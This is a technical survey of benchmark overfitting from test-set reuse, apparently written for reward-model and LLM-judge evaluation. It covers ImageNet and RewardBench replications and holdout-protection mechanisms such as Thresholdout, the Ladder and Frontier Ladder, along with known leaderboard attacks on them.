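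Individual teams have overfitted public leaderboards. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics challenge with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that ranked first on the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the private leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle tasks, graded the agents against the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

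### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Most benchmarks have no private half, so testing for overfitting requires new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), which researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then scored models from the previous ten years on both the old and new sets.

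| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, original set | Accuracy, new set | Rank, original set | Rank, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

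Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

drop = inflation on the old set + difference in difficulty between the sets + chance error on the new set

The chance error is at most about one point with 10,000 images, so it cannot explain the drop. To separate the other two parts, the paper compared older models with newer ones. Researchers had tuned the newer models on the test set for longer, so inflation should be larger for them and their lead should shrink on fresh images. Their lead grew instead, with each point of improvement on the old set corresponding to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set.

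They also found that small changes in labelling could produce drops of this size. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, but varied how often crowd workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Compared with the original set, models scored 11.8 points lower on the version where the pick rate averaged 73%, the lowest of the three, and 2.1 points higher on the version where it averaged 93%.

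Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to harder images, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still interprets their results that way. Recht and colleagues could not rule out inflation that affects every model equally, because it would leave the rankings and slopes unchanged. The experiment also points to a risk of using fresh labels in reward training. If new annotators choose or judge items slightly differently, the score on a new set can change by more than the inflation the developer wants to measure.

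Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) draws on this line of work to explain why benchmarks have been useful despite constant reuse. In a summary for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he concludes that model rankings carry over to new data but absolute scores do not. He cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

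Hardt does not extend this conclusion to today's language models. Developers train them on so much web text that nobody can control what the training data contains. Benchmarks also now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order at the top.

Stable rankings would help a reward-training team choose between candidates, but the team also needs the absolute score to decide whether a judge is good enough to supply the reward. The rankings are also less helpful when candidates are close, because the models that kept their places on the new sets were mostly several points apart. PNASNet and NASNet, which were 0.4 points apart on the old ImageNet set, tied on the new one, and late in a project most candidates differ by about that much.

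### Similar models make similar mistakes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the mild results. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about the same image. If two models with error rates μ1 and μ2 made independent mistakes, this would happen with probability

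μ1 · μ2 + (1 − μ1)(1 − μ2)

The average for these models would be 0.62, but the measured average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' item scores. At that correlation, the earlier formula for correlated candidates gives about 36% less inflation than for independent ones. Similarity also weakens the majority-vote attack, because near-copies of one model all contribute the same small advantage.

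Mania and colleagues calculate how many more models a test set can support when the models are similar. With 50,000 images, the standard guarantee covers about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, before any score is likely to be off by more than one percentage point. Allowing for similarity raises this number fourfold. If the models are also assumed to share a pool of easy images and err independently on the rest, it rises to about 100 million. For a fixed number of models, the fourfold gain corresponds to an error only a few per cent smaller, because the error grows very slowly with the number of models.

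Model similarity is the explanation that applies best to reward training. Mania and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, saved ten checkpoints from each, and found that the checkpoints were much more similar than chance would produce. Successive checkpoints of a single reward-model run should be at least as similar, because each starts from the one before. Automatic search can also produce similar candidates. In one search for network designs, 20 randomly picked candidates had an average accuracy of 96.8% and a similarity of 97.5%. Independent mistakes would give a similarity of about 94%.

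The protection is weaker when a project compares judges built on different language models. It is also weaker for policy checkpoints, because each checkpoint writes its own responses, and random variation in those responses adds error that the checkpoints don't share.

Similarity between models gives almost no protection against overfitting when the optimiser can see which items failed. In the earlier judge prompt example, 20 narrow instructions corrected 60 of the 500 items and raised agreement from 70% to 82%. The old and new prompts give the same verdict on 88% of the items, so they are more alike than the average pair of ImageNet models. But all 60 changes raise agreement on this set, and the gain may be entirely noise.

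### Wrong guesses reveal less when there are many classes

A judge's wrong choice between two responses reveals which one the human preferred, while an ImageNet model's wrong guess rules out only one of 1,000 classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that this difference limits what an analyst can learn from scores. For an analyst who knows nothing about the labels, the number of looks at the scores needed to inflate them by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

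They also attacked the real ImageNet test set, starting from the predictions of a model that was about 75% accurate. Their most effective strategy used only the few classes the model rated most likely for each image. After 5,000 looks, the attack raised the score by only about 3 points. With 5,000 looks at 50,000 coin-toss preference labels, the majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the ImageNet attacker started from a good model and had fewer uncertain images to work on.

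A preference label has only two values, so reward training doesn't get the protection against overfitting that more classes would give. Rating responses from 1 to 5 gives only a little protection, because a competent judge is usually undecided between two neighbouring scores.

Reusing a test set inflates scores less when judges reliably get many of its items right. Feldman and colleagues suggest applying the theory to only the items that are hard to classify. Suppose that any reasonable judge gets 300 of the 500 preference items right and that the other 200 are coin tosses, so true agreement is 80%. A majority-vote attack with 50 looks can gain only on those 200 items and raises the score to about 86%. If all 500 items were coin tosses, the same attack would gain 10 points instead of 6.

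### Responding only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed another explanation. If developers ignore every result except a clear improvement on the best so far, the scores can influence them only a few times, however many models they test. Their Ladder algorithm enforces this practice. Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community may have been following it unintentionally, but they found little in their data to favour this explanation over model similarity.

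*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) describes a related protection against overfitting. Worst-case bounds allow for an analyst who makes the best possible use of everything revealed so far. The paper models the analyst as a system that takes in each new result and produces the next query, and it limits how the system can use past results. Depending on those limits, the guarantees range from the rate for adaptive queries to the much better rate for queries fixed in advance. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, also satisfies such limits, and it overfits less than its step-by-step adaptivity would suggest.

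Both explanations depend on habits that a reward-training project may not have. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, the difference in accuracy between two models with a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.17 points, so a one-point gain is clear. On 500 preference items with 70% agreement and the same correlation, the standard error is 1.8 points. A team that waited for clear improvements would ignore almost every real refinement, so it will probably accept small gains and lose the protection that waiting gives. The protection from analysts forgetting past results also disappears if an optimiser uses every past score to propose the next candidate.

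*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that even a strict rule like the Ladder can overfit severely on a small sample. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that such rules protect less when developers track several criteria at once, but leaves open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

### Set size, a single team and automatic search

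A reward-training project does not necessarily wear out its set faster than a Kaggle competition does. The table compares the four largest accuracy competitions with the example project. The last column assumes a score of 70% in every case, so its values depend only on the number of items.

| Labelled set | Looks | Items | Looks per item | Standard error of a 70% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.14 | 0.09 points |
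| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 0.41 | 0.19 points |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 7.7 | 0.81 points |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 0.01 | 0.06 points |
| Example reward-training project | 160 | 500 | 0.32 | 2.05 points |

The project's looks per item fall within the range of the competitions, but the noise in each score differs. The worst-case error depends on looks per item, but the Kaggle results suggest that ordinary developers stay far below it. The winner's curse still inflates their best scores, in proportion to the standard error. Picking the best of 160 equally good, independent candidates inflates the score by about 0.5 points on the insurance set and 5.5 points on 500 preference items.

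Having a single team can raise or lower the risk of overfitting. Each Kaggle team learns mostly from the scores of its own submissions, while a reward-training team sees every score and carries its choices into the next iteration. But a single team can also agree to fix its candidates in advance or restrict who sees the scores, which thousands of competitors cannot do. Kaggle teams also have a reason not to chase the public score, because a private set decides the winner. A project without an audit set lacks that incentive.

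Automation raises the risk of overfitting mainly when the test set is small. In Hu and Tang's experiments, prompt optimisers' gains were overstated far more with 16 validation items than with 256. Bertran and colleagues tested research agents on much larger sets, and the agents didn't overfit when they saw only scores. Of the differences between public benchmarks and reward training, the smaller set probably raises the risk most, followed by optimisers that read individual failures.

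### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

In reward modelling, the closest counterpart to the rebuilt ImageNet test is the second version of RewardBench. The original, released in 2024 and widely used by developers to compare reward models, measures how often a model scores the better of two responses to a prompt higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts in six domains, and existing models scored about 20 points lower on it.

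*Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports the original scores for three of these models as a comparison for a new reward model. The table lists them beside the RewardBench 2 results and adds two domains that Malik and colleagues redesigned from the old test. "Focus" replaces the old domain of hard chat questions and tests whether a model prefers answers that stay on topic.

| Reward model | Average, old | Average, new | Hard chat, old | Focus, new | Safety, old | Safety, new |
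|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 88.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 93.1 | 70.7 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 92.6 | 94.7 |

A drop of this size could come from overfitting to the old test, but also from two other differences between the tests. The first is that in most domains of RewardBench 2, the model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. Suppose a model scores the correct response above any single wrong one 93% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would get all three right 0.93³ ≈ 80% of the time. They are not independent, because a model that underrates the correct response tends to get several comparisons wrong at once. If the scores of correct and wrong responses follow bell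 curves with the same spread, the figure is 84%. The format alone could therefore account for 9 to 13 of the 20 points.

The new test also covers harder material. The three models in the table scored only 41% to 43% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter, and 60% to 63% on mathematics. The original benchmark did not test precise instructions. On the two redesigned domains in the table, all three scored higher than before, despite the stricter format. If they had mainly memorised the quirks of the old prompts, their scores should have fallen there too, unless the new versions are easier.

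Malik and colleagues suggest that other developers may have optimised for the original benchmark. They trained their own reward models, without tuning the new benchmark to them, and scores on the original and new benchmarks agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models. But their models came from one training setup with two main data sources, which could also explain the closer agreement, since such models may rank consistently on any pair of tests.

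The scores are also too close for the rankings to help. The second version of the Skywork model beat the first by 0.6 points on the old test and trailed it by 1.4 on the new one. The new average weights six domains equally, and three of them have fewer than 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.2 points and the reversal could easily be chance.

### What a benchmark score predicts about the trained policy

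Even an unbiased score would be an incomplete guide to a reward model. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts results in two uses. In the simpler use, a language model writes 16 answers to each question and the reward model picks the best one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

RewardBench 2 scores were much weaker predictors of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 different reward models and measured its average score on nine other benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores gave worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similar results, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models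 barely improved the policy, because they had been built from a different base model or trained on different prompts.

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. This selection biases every result upward somewhat (the winner's curse), and it may hide differences in how easy it is to train a good policy with each reward model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found a weak correlation for existing benchmarks too. They recommend that a benchmark compare many good and bad responses per prompt, draw them from a variety of models, and ensure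 that the good and bad ones differ only in correctness.

Kim and colleagues also judged benchmarks by how well they predict over-optimisation. Benchmarks that predicted it extremely well were worse at predicting some other results of training, so the researchers advise using this measure as a tool rather than as the goal.

If the plateau that Malik and colleagues found is typical, a team that picks a slightly worse reward model because of a lucky score may still get a final policy that is nearly as good, as long as it doesn't also use the inflated score to decide how far to trust the reward.

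## Mechanisms that answer questions while protecting the set

Public test sets have stayed reliable under heavy reuse mainly because they are large and the models scored on them make similar mistakes. A set of a few hundred human labels has less of this protection, but the team that owns it can control what developers learn from each evaluation. Researchers have designed mechanisms that do this by withholding scores, rounding them or adding noise to them.

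### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single item can influence what a mechanism reveals. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a database. The definition compares two datasets that differ in one item. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes E,

P(outcome in E, first dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in E, second dataset) + δ

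With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. A score on n labelled items meets the definition if the mechanism adds enough random noise to mask the effect of swapping one item, which is at most 1/n. A developer who sees only such scores therefore learns little about the particular sample.

The protection also survives repeated use, because a series of private answers is itself private even if each question depends on earlier answers, although the guarantee weakens as the series grows (Hardt, 2015, *The reusable holdout*). Hardt suggests using such methods for a company's internal benchmark, which engineers consult repeatedly before releasing changes. A human-labelled set in reward training plays much the same role.

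Dwork and colleagues proved in 2014 that differentially private answers that are accurate for the sample are also accurate for the population, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gave a stronger and simpler version of the proof. Jung, Ligett and colleagues explain the result with a thought experiment in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019). Suppose that, after the mechanism has given all its answers, someone replaces the labelled set with one drawn at random from the sets that could have produced those answers, each weighted by its probability given the answers. The answers should be about as accurate for the substitute as for the original. Privacy means that the answers reveal little about which items were in the set, so the possible substitutes must on average resemble the population. The answers are therefore close to the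 population averages too.

### How Thresholdout works

The best-known mechanism of this kind is Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in their paper on holdout reuse. It works with a training set, which the developer can read freely, and a holdout set, which only the program can read. The person who runs it chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and occasionally larger ones. The program then works as follows:

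1. It adds noise of scale 2σ to T, which gives a working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, it checks the budget. If none is left, it refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise it computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the difference with the working threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the working threshold.

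When the two averages agree, the developer learns only that the holdout average is close to a number they already had. The program returns a score from the holdout set only when the averages disagree, so only disagreements use up the budget. In theory, the program can therefore answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements stays well below the square of that size.

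### Checking a judge with Thresholdout

In judge tuning, the query is the judge's agreement with human verdicts. The development set, whose disagreements developers read while they edit the prompt, serves as the training set. The table shows three invented versions of a judge, with a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 10, and omits the noise.

| Judge version | Agreement, development set | Agreement, holdout set | Score returned | Budget left |
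|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 72% | 74% | 10 |
| 2 | 78% | 75% | 78% | 10 |
| 3 | 86% | 75% | 75% | 9 |

The developer can see from the answer for version 3 that the latest edits only fitted the development items. The answer for version 2 is 3 points above the holdout score because Thresholdout allows any error smaller than its threshold.

Judge tuning can use up the budget quickly. If the developer keeps the edits from version 3, the development score of every later version will probably stay well above its holdout score, and each look will use one unit of the budget. Chance can also produce a gap that uses up the budget. With 500 items in each set and a true agreement of 70%, the two scores differ by more than 4 points about one time in six. Versions of the same judge make similar mistakes, so a chance gap for the first version would probably persist in later ones.

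Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee does not depend on where the candidate estimate comes from, so a developer can get around this by replacing the development score with any better guess. After the answer for version 3, the guess for version 4 could be 75% plus the change in the development score since version 3. The program would then use up budget only when new edits add a new gap.

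### The result on synthetic data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the pure-noise task described earlier, in which a classifier built from chance correlations scored over 63% on an unprotected holdout set of 10,000 items. When the analyst instead checked the features through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the mechanism prevented overfitting to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was within 0.04 of the true 50%.

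In this task, a worthless feature's correlations on the two sets differ by more than 0.04 only about 47 times in 10,000, so with a threshold of 0.04, most checks would return a number the analyst already had.

In another version of the task, 20 of the 10,000 features carried a weak real signal. A classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time on new data. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier without overfitting the holdout set.

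### How many labels the guarantee needs

The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. Suppose a team wants to make 100 checks (m = 100), with every answer within 5 points of the truth (τ = 0.05), a budget of 10 (B = 10) and a failure probability of 5% (β = 0.05). The theorem in the holdout paper sets the threshold at 3τ/4, or 3.75 points, and the noise rate at

σ = τ / (96 · ln(4m/β)) = 0.05 / (96 · 8.99) ≈ 0.000058

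This is about 0.006 percentage points. The noise has to be this small because the proof allows for the largest of several hundred random draws and still reserves most of the 5 points for other errors. But noise this small can hide one item's contribution only if the set is enormous. The number of items must be at least

n = 16B / (σ · τ) = 160 / (0.000058 · 0.05) ≈ 55 million

The theorem also offers an alternative formula that grows more slowly with the budget, but for these settings it gives about 2.6 billion.

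Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not intended for direct application. Their experiment used 10,000 items, looser settings than the proof needs, and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise, so the theorem does not cover it. The experiment's success is evidence about one simulated analyst.

Later researchers studied a simpler mechanism that adds Gaussian noise to every score and has no threshold. Jung and colleagues improved its guarantee, as did Rogers, Srebro and colleagues in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). The table shows the result of each formula for 100 checks and a 5% failure probability, along with two methods that return plain averages.

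| Method | Items for an error of 5 points | Items for an error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, all 100 checks fixed in advance | 1,700 | 415 |
| Gaussian noise, bound from Rogers and colleagues | 132,000 | 33,000 |
| Plain averages, new items for every check | 166,000 | 41,500 |
| Gaussian noise, bound from Jung and colleagues | 320,000 | 80,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 10 | 55 million | 14 million |

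All the guarantees for noisy answers require far more than a few thousand labels. At 100 checks, the better of the two later bounds requires only about a fifth fewer labels than collecting new ones for every check. The advantage grows with the number of checks, because the number of labels needed for noisy answers grows roughly with the square root of that number, while the number needed when collecting new labels grows at least in proportion to it.

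The bound from Jung and colleagues looks worse here because of the 5% failure probability. At a failure probability of 0.5% and an error of 5 points, it requires about 410,000 items, while the bound from Rogers and colleagues requires about 570,000.

A better proof may not tighten the error bound much. Rogers and colleagues designed a series of queries to make the Gaussian mechanism fail on 5,000 items. Its typical error was within a factor of 2.5 of the maximum their theory allows, even with 50,000 queries. They conclude that the main difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every possible analyst, including one who is trying to overfit.

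### Guess and Check

Rogers and colleagues therefore proposed Guess and Check, a method whose error bars depend on how much the analyst actually overfits. It splits the labelled data into two parts. For each query, any method can be used to guess an answer and a margin of error from the first part. The program checks the guess against the second part and releases it if it is close enough. Otherwise, the program releases a rounded score from the second part and widens the margins it will allow later. The accounting resembles the counting argument described earlier, because a query reveals almost nothing about the second part unless its guess fails.

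The tests of Guess and Check used simulated queries, most of which were random and did not depend on earlier answers. The rest were harder queries built from earlier answers, and they came at steadily longer intervals. With datasets of at least 2,000 items, Guess and Check answered more queries than simple alternatives such as splitting the data, and about 100 times more than the best bounds for the Gaussian mechanism alone could guarantee. In a run of 40,000 queries on 30,000 items, only four guesses failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within twice the actual error.

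The guarantee holds for any analyst, but the margins stay narrow only if the analyst rarely overfits. Rogers and colleagues tuned each mechanism for the queries in their test. An automatic optimiser that rewrites a judge prompt after every score would probably cause more failed guesses than these mostly random queries did. The benefit at 2,000 items is also modest in absolute terms, because splitting them supports only about seven adaptive checks at an error of 10 points.

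### SparseValidate

SparseValidate, which Dwork and colleagues describe alongside Thresholdout, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a judge's development score is more than 5 points above its holdout score. It stops after m questions or B positive answers.

This mechanism adds no noise and relies on the small number of possible answer histories. With 100 tests and at most 10 positive answers, there are about 19 trillion histories. By Hoeffding's inequality applied to all of them, about 7,800 items are enough to keep every holdout score within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. A simpler condition in the paper, n ≥ B · ln m / τ², requires 18,400. If the program stops after three positive answers, 4,100 items are enough, or about 1,000 if an error of 10 points is acceptable.

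Pass-or-fail answers are therefore the only mechanism so far whose worst-case guarantee works with a set of a few thousand labels. But when a judge fails, the developer gets no corrected score. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset to provide one.

### The Ladder

Developers usually care most about the best candidate so far. The Ladder, a leaderboard mechanism by Blum and Hardt, reports only that candidate's score. It stores the best score released so far. If a new candidate beats the stored score by more than a fixed step η, it releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the stored score.

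Suppose the step is 2 points and the best released score is 74%. If a judge scores 75.5% on the set, the developer sees 74%, and if it scores 76.8%, the developer sees 76%. The developer cannot tell whether the 75.5% judge was slightly better or much worse than the previous best.

The guarantee covers only the difference between the displayed score and the true quality of the best candidate so far. Because the Ladder does not estimate the quality of every candidate, the hardness results for general adaptive queries do not apply to it. With a well-chosen step, Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of the order of

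(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n items. They also prove that no mechanism can do better than sqrt(log k / n), even if the analyst fixes all the candidates in advance. The number of submissions hardly matters, but the cube root makes precision expensive, since halving the error takes eight times as many items instead of four. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, estimates that a step of 10 points needs about 1,000 items and a step of 1 point about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

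With the constants included, the bound for an error of 5 points over 100 looks requires about 400,000 items. That figure allows for a score that climbs from 0% to 100%. A judge that starts at 70% and could not plausibly pass 86% can trigger at most eight releases with a 2-point step. Counting only histories with at most eight releases reduces the requirement to about 19,400 items, which is still far more than most human-labelled sets contain.

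### The Ladder in simulation and on Kaggle submissions

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically. It releases a new score only if the improvement over the previous best is larger than its standard error, calculated from the item-by-item differences between the two candidates. They adapted the simulated majority-vote attack described earlier to the Ladder by combining only the random submissions that set a new record. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of many random submissions.

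They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items. Within the top ten, only the sixth and eighth places swapped on the private leaderboard, and only three neighbouring places changed order on the public one. After correction for multiple tests, the top submission differed significantly from only two of the next nine, those ranked eighth and ninth.

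The replay shows that the Ladder can hide most scores without distorting the final ranking. It provides little evidence about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because hardly any overfitting occurred in that competition and the teams had seen ordinary scores when they made these submissions.

### Attacks on the Ladder

Zheng found an attack on the version that sets its step automatically. The attacker submits a list of guesses that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a one and a zero in each new submission. If both changes are correct, the score rises by 2/n. The two submissions are otherwise identical, so the standard error of their difference is only about 1.4/n. Because the rise is larger than that, the program releases the new score. The attacker can repeat this until the score is close to perfect.

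Judge tuning could trigger the same weakness without any attack, because successive prompts often differ in only a few verdicts. On 500 items, an edit that corrects two verdicts and breaks none would count as a clear improvement, although it could easily be due to chance. A fixed step prevents such an edit from counting as an improvement.

The fixed-step Ladder is also weaker when one participant has several accounts, since each account has its own record of the best score. Zheng proves an error bound that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. A team creates the same problem if it keeps a separate best score for each developer or family of judges, and can avoid it by keeping one shared record.

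*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that works even with a fixed step and one account. Random guesses normally stop beating the best score after a few attempts. But an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few in each submission. These corrections keep pushing the score past the threshold, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores, and each one also shows how the random guesses did on the other items.

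Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds noise to each comparison and released score. On a set of n items, it reduces the worst-case error to the order of 1/n^0.4, and he proves that a mechanism that releases nearly exact scores cannot do better than about 1/n^(1/3). In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/sqrt(n) removed most of the attack's effect. This standard deviation is 3 percentage points on a set of 10,000 items but 13 on a set of 500, where the noise would hide nearly every difference developers care about.

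Hardt also showed that a better rate would require progress on answering general adaptive queries, and that progress had stalled at the time. The November 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues, described earlier, makes that progress. It estimates every candidate's score, so it can also report the best score.

### Several criteria at once

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means, but reward models often have to satisfy several criteria, and a team may want to compare them under different weightings. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Youssef Allouah and John Duchi prove that comparing models under different weightings can remove the Ladder's advantage.

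In their model, a developer submits a candidate and a user chooses how to weight the d criteria. The mechanism reports only the best score so far under that weighting. Both people can base their choices on earlier answers. For a fixed accuracy and failure probability, the number of items that k submissions require in the worst case is of the order of

- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed
- sqrt(k), if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k

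The second rate is the requirement for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. Between these two cases, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The result holds even if the mechanism returns an approximately best candidate without its score.

The proof uses the leaderboard to answer arbitrary questions. The analyst prepares a list of score profiles, each clearly the best so far under some weighting. To learn the population average of any function, the analyst submits a candidate with the next profile on the list, shifted slightly by that average. This candidate is the best so far under the matching weighting, so the leaderboard has to report its score. The analyst then subtracts the known profile from the reported score to get the answer.

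The length of the longest possible list, which Allouah and Duchi call the frontier capacity, limits how many questions the analyst can ask this way. If each new best must win by at least 2 points, the capacity is 51 for a single criterion, because a score can rise by 2 points at most 50 times. For three criteria that users compare only one at a time, it is 151. If users can choose any weighting of the criteria, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

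Under Pareto feedback, a program releases a judge's scores on all criteria unless an earlier judge did at least as well on every criterion. The table gives the expected number of releases for 200 random judges whose scores on different criteria are independent.

| Criteria | Judges released, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 6 | 126 |

With six criteria, the rule releases most judges' scores, so a majority-vote attack gets much of the feedback that the rule would hide if there were only one criterion.

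### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested this on published results from four collections of language-model tests, with five to ten criteria each. They divided each benchmark's items into a calibration part, a reused part and a held-out part. They used the calibration part to choose two models that tended to fail on different items. They then created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned each prompt to one of the two models.

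The attacker submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on all criteria if no earlier submission matched or beat it on every criterion. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In both cases, the attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote into one final router.

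A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. The table shows the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner, and the 90th percentile of the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out items.

| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar |
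|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. Pareto feedback gave worse results than scalar feedback on every benchmark, but scalar feedback also did poorly on all except HELM Lite. The scalar rule released every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a minimum step. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback and 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger steps reduced both rates further but can hide real improvements.

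These were deliberate attacks that used thousands of submissions. A reward-training project would check its holdout set far less often, though its smaller labelled set makes each score noisier.

### Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, Frontier Ladder, which extends the Ladder to several criteria. It keeps a set of released score profiles. For each new candidate, it checks whether some allowed weighting of the criteria would make the candidate better than every stored profile by a margin, adding noise to the comparison. If the candidate passes, it adds noise to the candidate's scores on all the criteria and stores them. It answers every request from the stored profiles.

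The check has to cover all the weightings, including those that no user has requested yet. Suppose one reward model is perfect on honesty and useless on safety, and the next is the reverse. If the current weighting puts all the weight on honesty, a check that used only that weighting would discard the second model, and the program would give the wrong answer to a user who asked about safety.

Frontier Ladder needs roughly the theoretical minimum number of items, apart from some extra factors, but its constants rule it out for small sets. For an error of 5 points, the algorithm uses a margin of 0.125 points to set its cap on releases. Even a single criterion can improve by that amount 800 times, so in a project with 100 looks the cap never applies. With three criteria and a failure probability of 5%, the noise formula gives a standard deviation of at least 1 point unless the set has more than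 30 million items.

### Rewards for helpfulness, honesty and safety

Suppose a team compares three reward models on human labels for helpfulness, honesty and safety. The table gives invented agreement rates.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% | 73.3% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 70% | 73.3% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 80% | 73.3% |

A Ladder that tracks the average would release a score for A and nothing new for B or C. Pareto feedback would release all nine scores, because each model is the best at something. The team might then decide that safety should count double and choose C. If C's lead on safety was luck, the labels would have influenced both the choice of model and the definition of the goal.

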